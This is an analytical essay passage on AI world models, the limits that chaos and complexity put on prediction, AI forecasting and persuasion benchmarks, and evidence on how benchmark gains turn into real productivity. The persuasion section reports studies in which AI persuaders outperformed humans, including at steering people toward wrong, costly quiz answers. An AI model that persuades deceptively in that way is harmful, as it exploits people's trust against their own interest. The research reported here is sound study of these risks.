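The resemblance between language and vision models was still weak. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the best score was about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong or poor alignment. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity give larger models higher scores simply because of their size. After correcting for this, they found little sign that models were converging in their overall arrangement of items, but the models still matched in which items they placed close together.

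Convergence would also be weak evidence of accuracy. Two students who learn from the same textbook will agree even where the book is wrong. AI companies train their models on overlapping text and pictures, so the models could converge on what people tend to write and photograph. Agreement between language models and vision models is stronger evidence, because a caption and a photograph have little in common except their subject. But a photograph, like a caption, leaves out most of what is true about its subject.

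In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan tested whether a model that predicts orbits well has also learned the law behind them. They trained a model on simulated orbits until it could predict the positions of planets extremely well. Newton's law of gravitation explains these orbits by a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them. When they trained the model further to predict forces, it did badly. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best described its force predictions. That formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

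This isn't surprising given value equivalence. Each planet in such a simulation follows a nearly perfect ellipse, so a system that has identified the ellipse can predict where the planet will be without any notion of force. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on the board game Othello, which tended to confuse different board positions that allowed the same next moves. Those positions were interchangeable in training, which only tested whether the models could predict a legal move.

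Vafa and colleagues also gave orbits and a few sample forces to three large language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. The forces the models predicted didn't follow Newton's law either, although their training data certainly covered it. A system can therefore have information without applying it to a new problem. These models are now old, so their failure is poor evidence about current ones.

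Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original failure was avoidable. They trained the same general type of network on orbits, but changed how it represented positions and handled small errors. Given a long stretch of a planet's path, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did, but given only the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of force. An ellipse is hard to identify from a tiny piece of it, so the network needed something closer to Newton's explanation. Restricting the network's input thus produced a deeper model without a larger network or more data.

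### More skill or more goals

These theorems don't imply that making a system more capable without changing what it has to do will make its model of the world more complete. A better planner with a single purpose may learn which details it can safely leave out. It may also never learn what its training doesn't test, as KataGo's weakness against rings of stones suggests.

A system that becomes reliably good at many more kinds of goals must have more information about the world, whatever its design. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Under that definition, a more intelligent agent often does have a more complete model of the world, because succeeding across such a range requires wide knowledge. But an agent can also score higher on their measure by getting better at goals that depend on things it already knew. If "more intelligent"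 means faster, quicker to learn or better at a particular test, the theorems don't support the claim at all.

Intelligence can still make accuracy easier to achieve. A system with more memory can keep distinctions that a smaller one would have to drop, and one that learns efficiently needs less experience to discover them. People are also likely to give a capable system more varied work, which would test more of its knowledge. But these advantages only provide the means or opportunity to learn. A delivery robot may have a perfect record on dry roads and have learned nothing about ice, and its owner can discover this gap only by giving it a route where ice changes the best choice.

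## How far prediction and persuasion can go beyond human level

An agent could know every law that governs its surroundings and still be unable to predict what will happen next month. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no real system could forecast like this, however intelligent, because it could never measure the starting positions exactly. Small measurement errors usually do little harm, but in chaotic systems they grow exponentially and ruin forecasts.

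Suppose an error doubles every τ days. A forecast that starts with an error of size ε, and becomes useless when the error reaches size Δ, will last for

T = τ × log₂(Δ/ε) days.

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times better extend the forecast by about 20 days, because they allow about ten more doublings (2^10 is 1,024). Another 20 days would require measurements a thousand times better again. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

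Heninger (2023) works out an example from pinball. A ball moves without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, it hits the disk where its surface faces a slightly different way, so it leaves at the wrong angle and drifts further off course before reaching the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5 (twice the distance between disks, divided by the radius). An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces, enough to make the ball miss a disk it should have hit in the centre.

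With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a player could predict about three bounces. A camera a million times more accurate, precise to the width of an atom, would let the player predict about 12. Quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement, and thinking harder about the measurements would not help.

People can still predict a lot about chaotic systems. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns, though in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

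They also think chaos could make it much harder to simulate a brain, as in Aaronson's example of a fast Einstein. Single neurons sometimes behave chaotically, and a simulation that used simplified neurons might then go wrong. Predicting what Einstein would have written on a given morning would be hard, but a program could think as well as he did without having the same thoughts, just as Einstein himself would have had different thoughts after a bad night's sleep. The simulation would fail only if the simplified neurons lost something his thinking depended on, and nobody knows whether they would.

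### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. One reason is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, in which small errors in the atmosphere grow so much faster than large ones that each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. An error in the position of a single cloud, for example, doubles much sooner than an error in the position of a large storm. If the first tenfold improvement added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, all possible improvements together could never add more than ten days.

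Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting moments in 2020, they ran a forecast from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere, compared it with the actual weather, and slightly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Error on the tenth day fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For a smaller set of 61 starting moments, they used 32 days of later weather to make the adjustments, and the forecasts remained useful by the normal standard for 27.5 days.

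Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is meant to predict. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in advance. Their adjustments were about as large as the errors such reconstructions normally contain, so the improved starting conditions are at least plausible.

Some of the improvement came from cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI weather program, its day-four error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the original starting conditions and adjusted GraphCast instead, which improved its forecasts about as much. Better forecasts therefore don't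 show whether the error came from the starting data or the program. When the researchers accepted only changes to the starting conditions that helped both programs, the gap between the programs' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%.

These programs also may not reveal the true limits of predicting the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI weather programs don't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) reports the same weakness in four recent programs. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of the air.

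Pangu-Weather has four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The one-hour version came closest to the error growth that physicists expect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, a more complete model of the world gave worse forecasts of the part people care about. AI programs trained on complete data made errors about seven times as large as programs trained only on the large, slow movements.

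It may therefore be easier to make GraphCast follow the real weather for a month than to predict the weather that far ahead. Vonich and Hakim offer a different explanation, that small errors may have little effect on large weather systems. Their targets were real weather rather than GraphCast's own output, which counts in their favour. But the experiment only looked for good starting points with hindsight, which is much easier than finding them from today's measurements.

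The success of AI weather forecasting is also a reason to be wary of estimates of what is impossible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recount an earlier estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10^30 years of records. AI programs now rival or beat the best physics-based forecasts after training on about 40 years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, so it doesn't apply to the new programs, which use a different method.

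### Controlling what nobody can predict

People don't always need to predict a chaotic system to get what they want from it. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger notes that professional players mostly avoid the disks. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. He took this as evidence that chaos limits their skill, but LessWrong readers disagreed in the comments. If professionals can keep a ball in play for days, as one claims, being unable to predict more than 12 bounces hardly limits their scores.

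A fast machine could even control the ball among the disks. If a magnet corrected the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, the error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the magnet would correct it again. This could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely without anyone predicting more than one bounce ahead. Similarly, engineers use fast control systems to confine the turbulent hot gas in experimental fusion reactors. A longer comment describes fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention as substitutes, because more of one reduces the need for the others.

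According to the same comment, if a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another flap somewhere could prevent one. This may be true, but finding the right flap would require predicting its effects weeks ahead, which chaos prevents. Small interventions are useful only over the period in which their effects can be predicted. A magnet can act many times within that period, but someone trying to stop a hurricane with tiny nudges can't.

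There are other ways to reduce the damage, such as ending insurance subsidies for houses on exposed coasts. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued more generally that a sensible user would ask a superintelligence for plans that work without predicting the unpredictable. This is a good answer where such a plan exists, but it is less help to an insurer who has to set next year's price for storm cover and can't know how many storms there will be.

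*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence but argues that this wouldn't stop it from outsmarting people. People face the same limits, so it would only have to predict or control a little better than they do.

### Problems too large to solve exactly

Some problems are too hard even for a computer that has all the relevant data. There are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips through 20 cities, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years to check them all and find the shortest. As with Pinker's search through every possible theory, more speed helps little. A computer a thousand times faster could check all the routes through only about 22 cities in the same time.

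The writer Ramez Naam and others argue from problems like this that AI can't advance rapidly. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen breaks the argument into steps: most important problems are of this kind, so even the most intelligent agent can solve only slightly larger ones, its results are therefore only slightly better, and that makes little difference in the long run. Branwen thinks each step is doubtful or false.

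Mathematicians have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities without checking every route, by ruling out huge numbers of them at once. The problem can be much larger if the answer only has to be nearly right. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route, a difference of less than five kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre trip.

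A slightly better solution can also be worth a lot. Branwen's examples include an athlete who wins by a fraction of a second and a delivery company whose profit is only a few per cent of its revenue. Small advantages also add up, but only if there are many rounds and no single loss is ruinous. A player who wins 55% of games against a rival will win more than half of a 100-game series about 82% of the time, and of a 1,000-game series about 99.9% of the time.

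An approximate answer is useless for some problems. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, and no known method can find the key to good encryption in a reasonable time. Branwen replies that spies rarely need to solve the mathematical problem, because they steal keys, tamper with computers in the post or exploit mistakes in the software. Encryption protects a message only from mathematical attack, and a more intelligent attacker might be better at all the other kinds.

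Heylighen (2026) uses the computational argument differently in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that real decisions involve so many interacting factors that no physical computer could evaluate every outcome, so nobody can write down a complete measure of how good each outcome is. Just 300 yes-or-no factors give about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But people make decisions without considering every combination, and Heylighen believes that language models learn from human writing which factors are relevant. His argument therefore rules out perfect decisions but does not settle how much better than ours a machine's decisions could be.

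*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that the theory of computational difficulty has no practical implications for the limits of AI. This seems too strong, given how well encryption works. But most results in the theory concern methods that must give an exact answer to every version of a problem, however large, and few practical tasks require that.

### Can a machine predict itself?

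David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem, found a limit that applies even to a machine with unlimited computing power and perfect data. *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) considers any device within the universe that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question. Suppose the question is "Will your answer be no?" Answering "yes" is wrong because the device didn't answer no, and answering "no" is wrong because it did. Every such device therefore has at least one fact about the universe that it can't correctly infer.

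In Wolpert's mathematics, the device's answer Y is either +1 or −1, and the unknowable fact is −Y. To be right, the device would need Y = −Y, which is impossible for either value. This holds whether or not the universe is deterministic.

He also proved that two devices can't both predict each other without error if people can set them up independently. For example, someone could ask device A whether B will say yes, and ask B whether A will say no. A is right only if the two answers are the same, and B is right only if they are different, so at least one device must be wrong.

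These theorems refute Laplace's picture for any intellect that is part of the world, but they have little practical importance. The unknowable fact is one that the device's own answer determines, and a second device could easily predict it. The proof does not rule out a machine learning how to cure a disease.

A more common difficulty is that people react to predictions about themselves. Suppose a traffic service announces what share of drivers will take a certain bridge, and the share who take it is 80% minus half the announced figure. If the service announces 60%, only 50% will take the bridge. If it announces 53.3%, the forecast will come true, because 80 minus half of 53.3 is about 53.3. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed in 1954 that a forecast that comes true despite people's reaction to it exists whenever that reaction changes smoothly with the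 announcement. Finding it requires knowing how people will react, so a better model of them would help.

### The best possible score

Even a forecaster who uses the available information perfectly will often be wrong. Suppose that, given everything anyone can know today, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the event a probability f can expect a score of

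0.7 × (1 − f)² + 0.3 × f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)².

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.21, which is the irreducible error. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster does only 0.01 better.

A better system could lower the limit itself by finding more information. For example, a poll might separate cases where the real chance is 90% from equally common cases where it is 50%. The average chance is still 70%, but the forecaster now knows which kind each case is. Someone able to influence the event could do better still.

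| Forecaster | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Says 50% | 0.25 |
| Says 60% | 0.22 |
| Says 70% | 0.21 |
| Uses the poll to say 90% or 50% | 0.17 |
| Makes the event 99% likely and says 99% | 0.01 |

Whether an error is irreducible therefore depends on what the forecaster can find out and do. The tosses in Legg and Hutter's coin game, for instance, were random only to players who couldn't measure the coins in the air. This is a reason to be careful with claims that people have already reached the limit, though useful new information may not exist for every question.

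### Can AI forecast better than trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that in forecasting and persuasion, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They thought this applied particularly to teams of people, and especially to those using simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

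A fair test of forecasting has to use events that haven't happened yet, because a test on past events can include clues about the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. A language model could similarly do better on questions about past events if its training text included news of what happened.

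The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, tests how well people and AI systems predict future events. The people include superforecasters, who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. In results from October 2025, adjusted for question difficulty, superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.081, about 20% lower than the best language model's 0.101. AI had already passed the median member of the public, and the institute later projected that it would catch up with superforecasters around the middle of 2027.

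These results are consistent with the prediction so far, but they aren't evidence that AI has stopped improving. Even if AI caught up with humans on schedule, the prediction would still be true, because it is that AI won't do meaningfully better than them. ForecastBench is an imperfect test of this, since many of its questions are about things like share prices and temperatures rather than politics.

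The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which anyone can compete on questions about current events. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth. In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal cup for the first time. The entrants include experienced forecasters, so this is evidence that AI can match skilled individuals.

A single win is weaker evidence that AI is meaningfully better, because first place doesn't show how large the lead was and luck plays a large part. Suppose two forecasters answer 60 separate questions about events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One always says 70% and the other always says 60%. The one who says 60% is the worse forecaster but will finish ahead about one time in six. It would take more than 300 questions for the expected difference between them to be twice as large as its typical random variation. Winning season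 after season would be much stronger evidence.

The cup also doesn't test the most demanding part of the prediction, which concerns teams. The average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than almost any one person's, because their individual mistakes partly cancel out. Since averaging improves on most individuals, they can't be at the limit of irreducible error. In a separate Metaculus contest in spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters still clearly beat a team of the best AI systems. Those systems are now old, so a new contest between such teams would be more informative than another individual win.

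The allowance for "simple automated tools" must also have limits. If the tools could include the best AI forecaster, the team could copy its answers, and no result could refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor presumably had in mind tools like a spreadsheet that averages the team's forecasts.

### Can AI persuade people better than experts can?

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Both groups are trained, and a donation is an action rather than just a change of opinion.

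Even if AI is three times as effective as human canvassers, most people could still refuse. Suppose 10% of people would give without being asked, canvassers raise this to 12%, and AI raises it to 16%. The AI has three times the effect, adding 6 percentage points instead of 2, but 84% of people still refuse. The ratio could also be quite different face to face, where canvassers often work and where trust and embarrassment may matter more than arguments. The paper is a preprint, and other researchers have yet to repeat the result.

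The result still contradicts the reasoning behind the prediction, which was that skilled people are already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve. A system had nearly three times the professionals' effect, so the limit must be well above what they achieved, at least for this task.

The exact prediction is harder to judge because it is about getting people to act against their own interest. Sending money to a fraudster would count, but donating the same amount to a good charity isn't obviously against the donor's interest, because many donors are glad to have given even though they have less money afterwards.

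An earlier experiment tested something closer to this part of the prediction. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a human or AI persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer. Following the advice cost them money when that answer was wrong. Overall, people chose the suggested answer about 68% of the time with an AI persuader and about 60% with a human one, and the AI was better at promoting wrong answers. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for success but were not professionals.

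AI has beaten professionals at getting people to give money away, and amateurs at getting people to make choices that cost them money. Neither result strictly refutes the prediction, but together they make it look unlikely to hold. The quiz also shows that deception is an easier route to harmful persuasion, because the persuader doesn't have to overcome people's self-interest. The participants believed the advice was right, so they didn't knowingly act against their interest.

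Heninger and Johnson suggest that a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate us if chaos makes our behaviour partly unpredictable. This is a good reason to doubt that it could control someone precisely for years, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could persuade them in a single conversation, where it can see how they respond to one argument before choosing the next. A fraudster who writes to a million people also doesn't need to know which of them will reply.

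An exact test of the prediction would compare AI with trained persuaders at talking people into harming themselves, which no ethics committee should allow. Researchers could instead rerun the quiz with professional salespeople as the human persuaders and keep the possible losses to a few dollars.

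## How much measured capability has turned into practical results

An AI system that forecasts or persuades well in an experiment may still benefit its users very little, because several things have to happen before a good test score leads to a practical result. When a model fixes a software bug, for example, the fix has to pass automated tests, the program's maintainers have to accept it, the company has to release a new version, and customers have to benefit from it. Researchers have measured AI's effect at most of these stages, and the gains usually shrink from one stage to the next.

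### The length of task an AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is the best-known attempt to express test scores in terms of work. METR pays professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act over many steps, then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%.

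A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), by the journalist Timothy Lee, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR also had only 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had timed people on just five of them (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

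METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

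### Why 80% reliability means much shorter tasks

Few employers would be happy with work that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, and this is several times shorter. The reason lies in the shape of the curve. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, and H is the 50% horizon, METR's curve has the form

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^k.

The left side is the odds of success, and k measures how steeply they fall as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of four to one. If k is 1, halving a task's length doubles the odds, so a task with an 80% chance of success is a quarter as long as one with a 50% chance. The following table is for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

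| Chance of success | Task length if k = 1 | Task length if k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 81 seconds |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

If failure came only from a constant risk of error at each step, as in the earlier calculation, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The real gap is usually wider because tasks of the same length differ in kind. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell which tasks the agent does reliably will get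 much more out of it than one who assigns tasks at random.

The value of an unreliable agent also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a person could do a task in time T, but lets an agent try first and spends time c checking the result. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person redoes the task whenever it fails, the average time saved is pT − c. For a one-hour task with a ten-minute check, an agent that succeeds half the time saves 20 minutes on average, and one that succeeds 80% of the time saves 38. If the check takes half an hour, the first agent saves no time on average.

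### Real work is messier than the tests

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. METR warns that people doing real jobs know their projects far better than the contractors it times, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. For example, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, because the code was poor or broke conventions.

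Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative sample of people, and that its tasks differ from real work in ways METR itself lists. For example, the tasks involve no other people or agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He goes too far when he says it is hard to name anything substantial we can learn from the graph, because an agent that can do a week of well-specified programming is more useful than one that can do four minutes of it. His objections are better reasons to distrust the number of hours METR reports than to deny that agents have improved.

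METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond programming to activities such as self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary screen and menus. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which avoid some of these problems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses these results to estimate the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside the companies. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for impossible or ambiguous requests, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's contractors may take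 up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the project, but even a tenfold correction would leave the extrapolations three to four times as long as Naam's estimates.

OpenAI's November figures do show rapid improvement. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

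These percentages are hard to compare over time, as OpenAI warns, because researchers may give better agents different work. If researchers use quick scripts for easy tasks and give agents harder ones every month, the success rate will understate the agents' improvement. It will overstate the improvement if researchers learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them.

Two other results from November suggest that judgement is a weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch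 expects of an employee, even though two had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

### Why two tests of paid work disagree

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, tries to measure paid work directly across 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own experience, and each task involves about seven hours of work on average. Other professionals then compared the AI's result with a human's without knowing which was which. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten the human in 83% of comparisons.

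The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. That figure is a year old and too dated to show what current agents can do, but it was far below the best GDPval result in 2025, when the top model matched or beat professionals in nearly half of the comparisons.

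Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, and a model gets clear instructions and the files it needs. The freelance projects include architecture, animation, video and audio, and many took longer. An agent had to produce a complete set of files that opened properly and fitted together, and one unusable file could ruin an otherwise good project.

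GDPval measures how often graders prefer the AI's work or call it a tie, and it weights every loss equally. A report that loses because of an ugly chart counts the same as one that loses because of a fatal legal error, though only the legal error could make the client lose a court case. A client may therefore still have to read everything a high-scoring model produces.

Newer GDPval results are harder to interpret, partly because one comes from an internal test that outsiders can't check. OpenAI gave no GDPval figure when it released GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, it used an internal successor with longer assignments, GDPval v2, and reported a gain of 6.2 percentage points over the previous model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

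The same article gives a more informative figure for reliability. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a benchmark of financial and statistical questions about real spreadsheets and reports. A company that runs the same analysis every month needs this consistency more than a single excellent answer.

### From code to software that people use

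Software offers the most complete evidence on what happens after a task is done, because developers leave a public record of nearly every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who hadn't adopted it by the later date might have been using some other AI privately.

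The coding tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code; tools that write and edit code alongside the developer; and, most recently, agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What the study counted | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
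| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Lines of code are a poor measure of output, because a good programmer may solve a problem by deleting code. But even if we ignore lines of code, the gain shrinks from 180% in commits to 30% in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern through the weak links described earlier, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage. With this elasticity in the simple formula given earlier, output would rise to only about 1.7 times its original level if an input that made up 80% of costs became unlimited.

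Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. MIT Sloan adds that downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match the extra releases.

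This doesn't prove that the extra apps are worthless. People have limited time for their phones, so a better app may take users from a worse one and leave total use unchanged. Demirer and colleagues considered this but found little support for it. They can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people haven't found them. They also had no data on software that companies write for their own use, where AI's help could be very valuable without increasing downloads.

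A July 2026 study of a single firm by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. This is broadly in line with the 2.5 times on GitHub, but both figures measure the same middle stage, and neither measures what a company earns.

Early evidence was much worse for AI. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them faster (Philipp Dubach, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, 2026). The result is dated because the tools were from early 2025, but the developers' mistake is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

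METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions an update, published that month, on METR's attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the uncertainty range for both estimates included no effect. The trial had also become hard to run because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. They stayed out or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, which probably made the measured gain too small.

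### Profits and revenue

AI use has spread faster among companies than reported effects on profit. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of all respondents who reported any effect from AI on profit stayed at 37%.

These figures could miss real benefits from agents. The first covers only large companies, and the second would stay the same if every company that already profited from AI profited ten times as much. Competition can also pass the benefit to customers. If all accounting firms save a fifth of their costs and cut their prices to match, their clients gain while the firms' profits stay the same. Still, if agents were bringing large and obvious savings to most companies that use them, more managers would probably have noticed by now.

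AI sellers have done much better. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Customers who keep paying more every year presumably think they are getting some value. Their spending is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because buyers have a reason to care whether the product works in their own business.

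However, revenue measures what buyers expect to gain from AI, and some may be experimenting. Others may be buying it because their rivals have it, like law firms that prepare ever longer cases against each other. Revenue can also understate value, since someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot might be willing to pay $200.

Data on OpenAI's researchers give an unusually direct indication of how much heavy users value AI agents. The median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost about $2,400 a day at public prices, or $600,000 over a 250-day working year. In a survey of 101 of the researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the agents. But this choice was hypothetical, and the researchers also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind the newest models.

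### Does AI speed up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. At that time, the company didn't attribute any sustained doubling of its progress to AI. That matters because, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has promised further security measures for when AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

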